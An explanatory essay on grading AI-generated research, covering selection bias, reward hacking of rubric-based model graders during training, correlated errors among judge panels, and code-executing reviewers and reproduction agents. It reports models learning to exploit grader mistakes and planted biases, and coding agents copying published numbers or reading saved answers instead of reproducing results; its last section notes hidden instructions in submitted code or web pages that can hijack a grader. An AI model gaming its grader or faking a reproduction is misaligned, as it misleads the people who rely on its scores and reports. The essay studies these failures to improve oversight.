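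The experiment measures how strongly test scores influence the choice, but not how much that influence inflates the systems' published results. When the validation and test scores agree, as they often do in ordinary use, the inflation may be small. The 200 trials came from only 20 projects, so the tiny p-values that Luo and colleagues report overstate the certainty, though a jump from 0% to 49% is still too large to attribute to chance.

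### Repeated selection in the AI Scientist-v2

The AI Scientist-v2 makes many such choices in a single project. It builds a prototype, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. According to Yamada and colleagues, a language model picks the best version at the end of each of these four stages, and the next stage starts from that version's code. The system also makes choices within each stage, based partly on whether the plots are clean.

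If an inflated result wins one stage, every later version can therefore inherit its error. If each of the four stages offered five new candidates, there would be 20 chances for an inflated result to enter, as in the first calculation. The system reruns the winner of each stage with different random seeds and reports the average, which reduces the effect of a lucky run but doesn't remove a leak.

The search method was partly inspired by AIDE, a coding agent that gives each version a single score such as validation accuracy. Going back to such a score would fix the problem in the swapped-score experiment, but duplicates shared between the training and validation sets would still inflate the validation score.

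### The Automated Reviewer as a yardstick

Sakana AI and its partners also use a model grader to measure their progress. They had the AI Scientist write papers using language models released between 2023 and 2025, and the Automated Reviewer scored them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that newer models got higher scores, and that a straight line through the results explains about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Each point averages only three or six papers, but the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance.

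Scores also rose by well under a point on a ten-point scale as the number of experiments the system could try increased from about five to 30. The paper presents these trends as a strong sign that future versions will be much more capable.

Newer models' papers get higher scores from this reviewer, and some of that improvement is probably real, since the reviewer predicts conference decisions better than chance and newer models are better programmers. Clean plots can't have raised the scores directly, because the reviewer works from the text of the PDF. The system also did not train on the reviewer's scores, and doing so would have made the scores much less trustworthy.

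But the trend doesn't show that more of the results are true. Suppose the reviewer gives 5 to papers with striking results and 3 to the rest. If the share of papers with striking results rises from 20% to 50%, the average score rises from 3.4 to 4.0, whether the additional striking results are discoveries or leaks. The trend with more experiments is especially hard to interpret, because a longer search gives the system both more good ideas and more inflated scores to choose from.

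In ResearchArena, Claude Code's papers got higher manuscript-only scores than Codex's but matched their own artifacts less often, so selecting work by such scores is a practical concern. To interpret a trend in average scores across model generations, someone would have to check the artifacts of a random sample of papers from each generation and report the share of sound papers beside the average score.

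Selection can also happen more slowly, without a training algorithm. Whenever developers compare configurations of a system and keep the one with the higher score, they select for whatever the reviewer scores highly.

### How training exploits a grader's mistakes

When a grader's score serves as the reward in training, selection happens at every step. In the experiments below, the grader marks answers against a rubric, much as PaperBench's judge does, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

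reward = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight

where "met" is 1 or 0 for each criterion. The training method, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question. It then compares each answer's reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely in future, and answers below it become less likely.

Scaling rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers can turn a small grading mistake into a strong training signal. Suppose 15 of 16 answers get a reward of 0.6, and one gets 0.7 because the grader credited it with something it doesn't contain. That answer is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and it would be just as far above if the mistaken credit were only 0.01. The model learns to produce more answers that trigger the same mistake, and those are rewarded too.

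In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

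Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria for medical questions and wrongly gave credit on 10.3%. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected the credits that the model had gained since the last check. That share rose from 39% early in training to 65% on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The increases mean that the model being trained was increasingly learning to produce answers that the grader misjudged. They don't mean that the grader itself got six times worse, because the 10.3% has a different denominator.

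With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Both graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A paper-writing agent could exploit the same errors by mentioning a "fair baseline" without explaining how it ran one.

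### When the scores part ways

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same problem in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The table combines its results with those of the previous study.

| Subject | Training grader | Independent measure | What happened to the independent score |
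|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | HealthBench | Still rising at the last check |
| Medicine, Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600 |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell to about 46% by step 600 |

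In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, the training grader's score kept rising to 72% while Claude's fell. Someone watching only the training grader's score would have seen progress and kept training a model that was getting worse.

The independent measures are also model graders and can be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a grader that is too harsh or too lenient by a constant amount would shift its whole curve, which couldn't make that curve fall while the other rises. That rules out a fixed bias, but Claude might have given lower scores as the trained model's style changed, for reasons unrelated to quality. If both graders instead missed the same fault, their scores would rise together and the divergence would look smaller than it was.

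Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided some of this uncertainty by introducing the bias themselves. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary grader's score whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. They also kept the original score, so they could see when the two scores diverged.

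The model began to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it never did, perhaps because it so rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. It exploited a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers, since training was then reinforcing the feature anyway. This suggests that a research agent would quickly learn to exploit a grader's bias toward large improvements or formal notation, because good papers often have both.

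The harm also showed on other tests. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1, below its starting score, when training included a bonus for self-praise.

None of these experiments trained a model to write papers or run experiments. The trained models were small, and GPT-4o-mini was an old grader by 2026, so the step counts are weak evidence of how soon a current research agent would start to exploit its grader. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. But they saw a similar rise in wrongly credited criteria with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so small model size alone is less likely to explain the problem.

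### What slowed the decline

A stronger grader mainly reduced grading mistakes, but it couldn't fix flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the original model. The three-member panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but the same panel preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

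The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should contain. A rubric for research papers would have the same problem. It could require a baseline, a separate test set and an error bar, and an agent could supply all three even though the test set was full of training photographs.

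Yang and colleagues tried ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. They still applied the same criteria to all answers to the same question. In the science run, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average late score from 50.4% to 57.4%; in the medical run, the score rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. The method slowed the decline in the science score but did not stop it: the score still fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

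Ending the training early would have worked better than either. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, well above the modified run's later average of 57.4%. To know when to stop, the developers need a score that the training doesn't use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it was too expensive to grade every answer but affordable for a check every 20 steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They let the model see the rubric while it wrote an answer, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. This likelihood rose while the model was improving and levelled off or fell when the model stopped improving. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The sign shows when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault outside the rubric that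 the panel also misses.

Other researchers change the grader before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics, and cites earlier work that averages the scores of several reward models. Averaging can cancel out the quirks of individual graders, but only if those quirks differ.

### Judges that favour similar models

Model graders often score their own writing too highly, a bias called self-preference. Using a different model as the judge may not solve this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also favour other models that make the same mistakes as they do.

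Nine models judged whether answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions were correct, without seeing the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had got only 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues started from a statistic that compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often they would be by chance:

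similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate would by chance both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

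All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Part of this was deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After correcting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment of what is correct, so it will accept an error it would have made itself, even if it has no preference for a familiar style.

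More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this pattern among 130 models, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and more shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or earlier on questions with fixed answers, so they don't measure how similar today's models are when they review papers.

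A second judge may share the first one's weakness, though the evidence from Wang and colleagues' training experiments is mixed. One model that received a bonus for praising itself scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, well below the 33.3 of a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored slightly higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features. In their medical runs, though, the self-praising model did worse on both kinds of test.

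### Three graders with correlated errors

A small calculation shows how much shared errors weaken a panel. Suppose three graders each miss 20% of flawed papers. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same flawed paper 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that on 40% of papers the three graders always give the same verdict, because the same features sway all of them, and that they judge the other 60% independently. Each still misses 20% of flawed papers, but the chance that all three miss one is

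0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2³ = 8.5%

or more than ten times as high. The correlation between any two graders' errors is then 0.4. That is close to the average of 0.391 that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured for a panel of nine language models.

A standard formula converts *k* graders with an average correlation of *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

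Three graders with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 3 / 1.8, or about 1.7, independent graders. The nine in the study were equivalent to 2.18. All nine were wrong on about 51 of every 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1 / *ρ*, so no panel with a correlation of 0.4 can be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent graders.

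The same problem affects the choice of a winner. Suppose 20 papers are equally good, and each grader's score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The last column of the table shows how far the winner's average score would exceed its true quality.

| Panel | All graders miss a flawed paper (%) | The majority misses it (%) | Winner's excess score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
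| One grader | 20 | 20 | 1.87 |
| Three independent graders | 0.8 | 10.4 | 1.08 |
| Three graders with a correlation of 0.4 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 1.45 |

Even a thousand graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 would leave an excess of about 1.18 points, more than three independent graders would leave. Averaging removes the errors peculiar to each grader, but the shared errors remain and determine which paper wins.

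Graders with different weaknesses are hard to find. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. Using different models still helped somewhat, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in training seed.

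These correlations come from tasks where every judge had a chance of finding the right answer. A panel that reads only the manuscript has no chance of finding a silent error that leaves no sign in the paper, even if its graders come from many different companies.

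## How much does it help to let the grader run the code?

A grader that runs the code can find errors that a panel of readers can't, but only if it runs the right test. If it repeats the leaf paper's evaluation on a test set full of training photographs, it gets the same 82.8% as the paper. To discover that the program labels only 60% of new photographs correctly, it has to examine the data, change something and run the program again, or supply its own photographs.

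### Four uses of execution

| What the grader does | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' script | Invented or miscopied numbers | Any silent error still in the script or the data |
| Inspects the data while the script runs | Duplicates, undisclosed samples, synthetic data, a metric that skips photographs | A badly run baseline, model choice by test score |
| Changes one setting and reruns | A badly run baseline, preprocessing on all the data, a faulty metric | Anything the grader doesn't think to change |
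| Tests on data the authors never had | Inflation from duplicates, preprocessing or model choice by test score | A badly run baseline, and the reason for a lower score |

A successful rerun is good evidence that the authors didn't invent a number, as long as the program computes it. A script that just prints 0.828 also gives the same answer every time. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), which proposes that conferences examine code before the manuscript, therefore includes a stage for monitoring the run to confirm which parts of the code produce the reported results.

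Code can reproduce a paper's numbers without doing what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked 96 repositories written by a research agent and found that 33 reproduced their reported numbers. Eight of those 33 had code that didn't match the report. One repository in the study claimed an improvement from one statistical technique but implemented another. An auditor that only compared numbers would have passed all eight, while the reading stage of the researchers' own system caught seven.

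A reviewer that can run code can change one input to check whether a program does what its paper claims. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a model reviewer that ran the code of a paper on generating 3D city scenes from written instructions. The reviewer kept the scene and the random seed fixed and changed the instruction from "university campus" to "industrial district". Both runs produced images, and either run alone would have looked fine, but the program had passed the same description to the renderer each time.

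Testing on new data can reveal inflated scores even when nobody suspects a particular cause. A lower score doesn't prove that the authors made a mistake, because photographs from another season or camera may be harder, so the new photographs should come from the same kind of source as the old ones. Even then, a baseline with the wrong setting will also do badly on the new photographs, so the comparison between the methods can still be wrong.

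### Three cheap checks

**Hashing rows across splits.** A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, and identical data always gives the same string. The grader stops the script just after it has divided the photographs, so that it checks what the program will actually use, and then runs something like this:

```python
from hashlib import sha256

def fingerprint(photo):
    return sha256(photo.tobytes()).hexdigest()

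seen = {fingerprint(p) for p in train}
copies = [p for p in test if fingerprint(p) in seen]
```

The code computes a hash for each of the 9,000 training and test photographs instead of comparing 8 million pairs. It hashes the pixels because two files with the same picture can have different names or dates. For the same reason, the grader would leave out row numbers when checking a table. This check would have found the repeated arithmetic expressions in the AI Scientist-v2's paper.

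Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, so hashing misses mirrored, cropped or recompressed copies. The grader can also hash the mirror image of every photograph to find mirrored copies, but finding near-copies in general requires a slower comparison of how the pictures look.

**Comparing resolved configurations.** A program often combines default settings, a configuration file and options that someone typed at the start. The resolved configuration is the final set of values it uses. The grader prints it for both methods and lists the differences:

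| Setting | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Mirrored photographs | Yes | No |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A grader that reads only the configuration file could miss a difference that comes from a default. The list only shows where to look, so the next step is to rerun the baseline with the same training as the new method, or with the settings its inventors recommend. In the earlier example with the wrong flag, that run would have raised the baseline from 80 to 85 and eliminated the new method's lead. If the flag applies only to the baseline, a comparison with the new method won't reveal the mistake, so the grader also needs the baseline's original instructions.

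**Retraining after removing duplicates.** Before retraining, the grader can score the copied and new test photographs separately. In the leaf example, the program would score 100% on the 570 copies and 60% on the other 430. That gap suggests the program memorized the copies, but they might also be easier. To find out, the grader removes the 570 copies from the training set, retrains the program and tests it on all 1,000 photographs. If the copies were no easier than the rest, the score falls from 82.8% to about 60%.

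A smaller training set can also lower the score, so the grader should train a control model on a training set with 570 other photographs removed, none of which has a copy in the test set. If the control still scores about 82%, memorization explains nearly all of the drop. This check takes the most compute of the three because it needs two training runs, and a careful grader would repeat both with several random seeds.

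### The label-noise test

The experiment in which Luo and colleagues secretly flipped test labels is also a way to detect faulty results without knowing what to look for in the code. If a classifier gives the true one of two labels a share *a* of the time and the researchers flip a share *n* of the labels, its expected score is

*a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*n*

The first term counts correct answers whose labels stayed the same, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match a flipped label. With 20% of the labels flipped, a perfect classifier scores 80% and one that is 95% accurate scores 77%. Nothing in the examples shows which labels the researchers flipped, so an honest classifier can beat 80% only by luck. On 10,000 test examples, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points.

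The four AI Scientist-v2 runs that reported 97% to 100% were far above the limit. Even the lowest score, 97.48% with 30% of the labels flipped, is about 60 standard errors above the 70% limit, so chance can't explain it.

Luo and colleagues designed the test to catch agents that peek at the test labels, but when they read the code, they found no peeking. The high scores came from the runs on subsampled or made-up data, which the papers sometimes didn't disclose. Random subsampling can hardly explain a score of 100%, because even on 20 examples, a classifier that hadn't seen the test labels would match them all only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Made-up data without flipped labels would easily explain it. The test therefore shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause.

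Checking the score also misses cases. One AI Scientist-v2 run used the wrong data and scored 80.3%, which is within sampling error of a legitimate result. Agent Laboratory scored 66% on synthetic data in a run where the limit was 70%. Neither score looked suspicious, and Luo and colleagues found the substitutions by inspecting the code.

A grader could adapt the test to submitted code. Suppose the leaf program reports 90% accuracy, and the grader flips 20% of the test labels before the script loads them. A correct program should now score about 74%. If the script uses synthetic leaves instead, the score stays at 90%. If it trains on the test file, it can learn the flipped labels and score above 80%. If the training folder contains separate copies of test photographs, hashing is the better check, because those copies keep their original labels and the score falls much as a correct program's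 would.

### Measured gains from running the code

To measure what execution adds, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only whether it can run code. OpenAI came close to this in its work on the model it uses to review code changes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that human evaluators found GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could both see the whole repository and run code. Training a model specifically for review improved results further.

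That comparison separates the effect of access from that of training, but access includes both running code and seeing more of it, so many of the gains may come from reading the files that a change affects. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure measures usefulness rather than accuracy, since a developer can ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one.

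FactReview provides a cleaner test. The system splits a paper into claims, checks them against the literature, derivations, experimental design and code, and then runs some of the paper's experiments. It labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. Yue and colleagues compared these labels with human annotations, and on the 28 papers that had code, they also tested the system without letting it run code.

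| FactReview on 28 papers | With execution (%) | Without execution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or doubtful claims wrongly labelled supported | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Sound claims labelled supported | 80.0 | 76.8 |

These papers contained 510 faulty or doubtful claims and 680 sound ones, so running the code prevented about eight wrong endorsements and let the system confirm about 22 more sound claims. Both improvements are small, probably because the system got usable evidence from a run for only 8 of the 28 papers. The second row doesn't measure false alarms, because the system may label a sound claim it doesn't support as merely unverified.

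In FactReview, reading the experiments critically mattered more than running them. When Yue and colleagues removed the check on experimental design, wrong endorsements across all 300 papers rose from 6.8% to 12.7%. They also swapped the underlying model on 60 papers and changed nothing else. The rate was 7.2% with GPT-5.5 and 8.5% with Claude Opus 5.0. When either model judged the claims in a single call, without FactReview's checks, the rate was at least 26.8%. Most of the improvement over a single call therefore comes from the organised checks, and a smaller part comes from execution. There is no sign that the improvement depends on one particular model.

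Shen and colleagues also held the model constant, using GPT-5.4 in all three auditors of their 96 repositories. In 28 of the repositories, the code and the report differed in a way that a reader could in principle find. One auditor adapted the detection method of Luo and colleagues and ran nothing. The other two, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the researchers' own system, ReAgent, could run code. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

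| Auditor | Mismatches flagged (%) | Sound repositories flagged (%) | Correct on whether the results reproduce (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted reading method | 100 | 97 | – |
| Codex | 68 | 69 | 79 |
| ReAgent | 82 | 24 | 91 |

The adapted reading method flagged nearly everything, so its perfect true-positive rate is uninformative. Codex could run code but was no better than guessing at finding mismatches. ReAgent did much better, but it looks for these mismatches before it runs anything, by listing the report's claims and searching for the code behind each one. Its lead in the first two columns therefore comes from better reading. Execution matters in the last column, where always answering "not reproduced" would have been right 66% of the time.

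Seven of the 96 repositories leaked test data or labels. These detection rates combine all kinds of mismatch, so they don't measure how often leakage is caught.

Execution can also make a correct objection easier to accept. Trębacz and colleagues aim to make a comment only when it is worth the reader's time:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer's comment is right half the time, saves 60 minutes if it is right, and wastes another 10 if it is wrong. If checking it takes 20 minutes, the comment saves a net 5 minutes on average (30 − 20 − 5). If the grader attaches a short run that shows the fault, and this cuts checking to 5 minutes, the net saving rises to 20 minutes. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described spending an hour on a comment about her own code before realising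 the reviewer was right.

### Agents that reproduce papers

Models used to struggle to reproduce published results, even with the code and data. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests agents on this with 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, an agent gets the code, the data and a short description, and has to install the software, run the right script and answer questions about the output. At the easiest level, it gets the output of a finished run. The best agent in the original study solved 60% of tasks at the easiest level and about 20% at the hardest.

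*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected the benchmark's hardest level and tested newer agents on 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and several others solved 38.

The software around the model mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.4 could run code in both setups, but it solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex software and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own software. Agents usually succeeded when they repaired the fault that had stopped a script, but did much worse when they replaced the original code with their own.

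These agents also help people. In a small randomized study by Nadgir and colleagues, five researchers, all among the paper's authors, reproduced results 2.11 times as fast with an agent as they did alone. The study measured time but did not independently check whether the reproduced numbers were right.

Success at reproducing results depends heavily on how well the original authors prepared their files. CORE-Bench takes its papers from a site that stores code in a form meant to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) used 54 papers with messier files. Many of the papers had missing software or folder names that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code reproduced 93.4% of 221 results, and Codex reproduced 62.1%. Codex was running GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved 38 of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks.

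At these rates, a grader that treats a failed reproduction as a sign of fabrication would also flag sound papers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have invented numbers that never reproduce, and the other 900 are sound. An agent that reproduces 93.4% of sound results would also fail on about 59 sound papers, so 37% of its failures would be false alarms. At 62.1%, it would fail on about 341 sound papers, and 77% of its failures would be false alarms. The agent should therefore report why a run failed, and count only a completed run with a different result as evidence against the paper.

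Even a perfect score on these benchmarks measures only an agent's skill at the first use of execution, because none of the tasks requires the agent to object to a leak.

### Graders that skip the run or misread it

A grader that can run code may still take the answer from somewhere else. Nadgir and colleagues found that 20 of the original 45 hardest tasks allowed such shortcuts. For example, an agent could read the answer in a saved results file or a finished document without reproducing anything. In another case, an agent found its data folder empty because of broken links. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

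Giving an agent the paper can lead it to cheat. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code was missing, and ran each one three times. Without the paper, Claude Code and Codex always said that reproduction was impossible. When they also had the PDF, Claude Code was right in only 19 of 30 runs (63.3%) and Codex in 27 (90.0%), because they sometimes copied the published number.

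Alizadeh and colleagues then added an instruction to look for defensible analyses that came close to the published results. On the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code was right 70.0% of the time and Codex 60.0%. The researchers attribute these scores to the instruction, but the agents also had the paper's PDF. Compared with the PDF alone, adding the instruction made Codex worse and Claude Code slightly better, so for Claude Code, access to the paper seems to be what lowered accuracy. A safer design would have one agent run the code without seeing the published results and another compare its output with the paper.

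Agents also misread output from runs that worked. Of 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, 18 came from reporting the wrong measure or doing the wrong calculation. In one, GPT-5.4 correctly computed four scores and then reported the wrong one. The agents' confidence didn't help to find such mistakes, because it didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On average, they gave their answers a 32.1% chance of being right, but 93% were right.

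FactReview guards against this by accepting a run as evidence only if the dataset, the metric and the trained model all match those in the claim. Under this rule, a grader that tested 100 photographs to save time could not use the result to reject a claim about 1,000. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Codex made nearly the same mistake when it ran a simplified version of an experiment to save computation and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement. ReAgent ran the full evaluation and reproduced the improvement.

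### Cost, missing files and chance

FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper. For papers where it completed at least one experiment, the total was $14.40, including $10.30 to run the code. AAAI-26's manuscript-only reviews cost less than $1 per paper. Reviewing all 22,977 papers at the conference for $14.40 each would cost about $331,000.

Even that figure covers only small experiments. FactReview had an hour and one graphics processor for each paper, and it trained models only for the most important claims. For their human study, Nadgir and colleagues chose papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computing. If an experiment took a month on hundreds of processors, a grader would have enough computing power to inspect its data and evaluate a saved model, but not to retrain the model.

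Many papers never get as far as the bill. The table follows FactReview's 28 papers with code, after up to three rounds of repairs.

| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| The authors released code | 28 |
| The files were available and the software installed | 19 |
| At least one experiment finished | 14 |
| The grader found the number it needed | 11 |
| The number matched the conditions of the claim | 8 |

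Shen and colleagues excluded 79 of 188 repositories because the data or a trained model was unavailable. In one of the repositories they kept, a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page saved under the wrong name. ReAgent ran the part it could and got 30.66 instead of 32.24. It correctly reported that the missing model had blocked the check, rather than treating the lower number as a contradiction.

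Private data causes a similar problem, because a hospital may be unable to share patient records with a conference. The hospital could run the hashing check itself and report only the number of copies. This would catch honest mistakes, but the conference would have to trust that the hospital had run the check on the right data.

Randomness limits what a grader can conclude from a small difference between its score and the reported one. Suppose the leaf program's score varies with a standard deviation of one point when it is retrained with new random seeds. The difference between the authors' run and the grader's then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so a score of 88.5% doesn't contradict a reported 90%. Averaging five reruns reduces this only to about 1.1 points, because the authors' single score is still uncertain. With the authors' seeds and logs, the grader could often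 repeat the same random choices. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of the AI research systems it surveyed release their code, but only 38% release seeds and records of their runs.

Submitted code can also attack the grader. A program might delete files, steal passwords or change its own score, and a comment in it might contain instructions for the model that reads it. CORE-Bench and FactReview both run code in isolated environments. AI Engineer's account of its 2025 World's Fair warns that network access also allows attacks, because an agent can pick up hostile instructions from a web page and pass them to the process that runs code. If that process can also read private files, the attack can expose those files as well as produce a wrong grade.

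Cutting off the network also has a drawback, because many submissions download their data or software when they start. A grader could fetch the listed files first, disconnect the machine, and then run the submitted code. The grader's verdict should come from a separate process that the submitted code can't modify.
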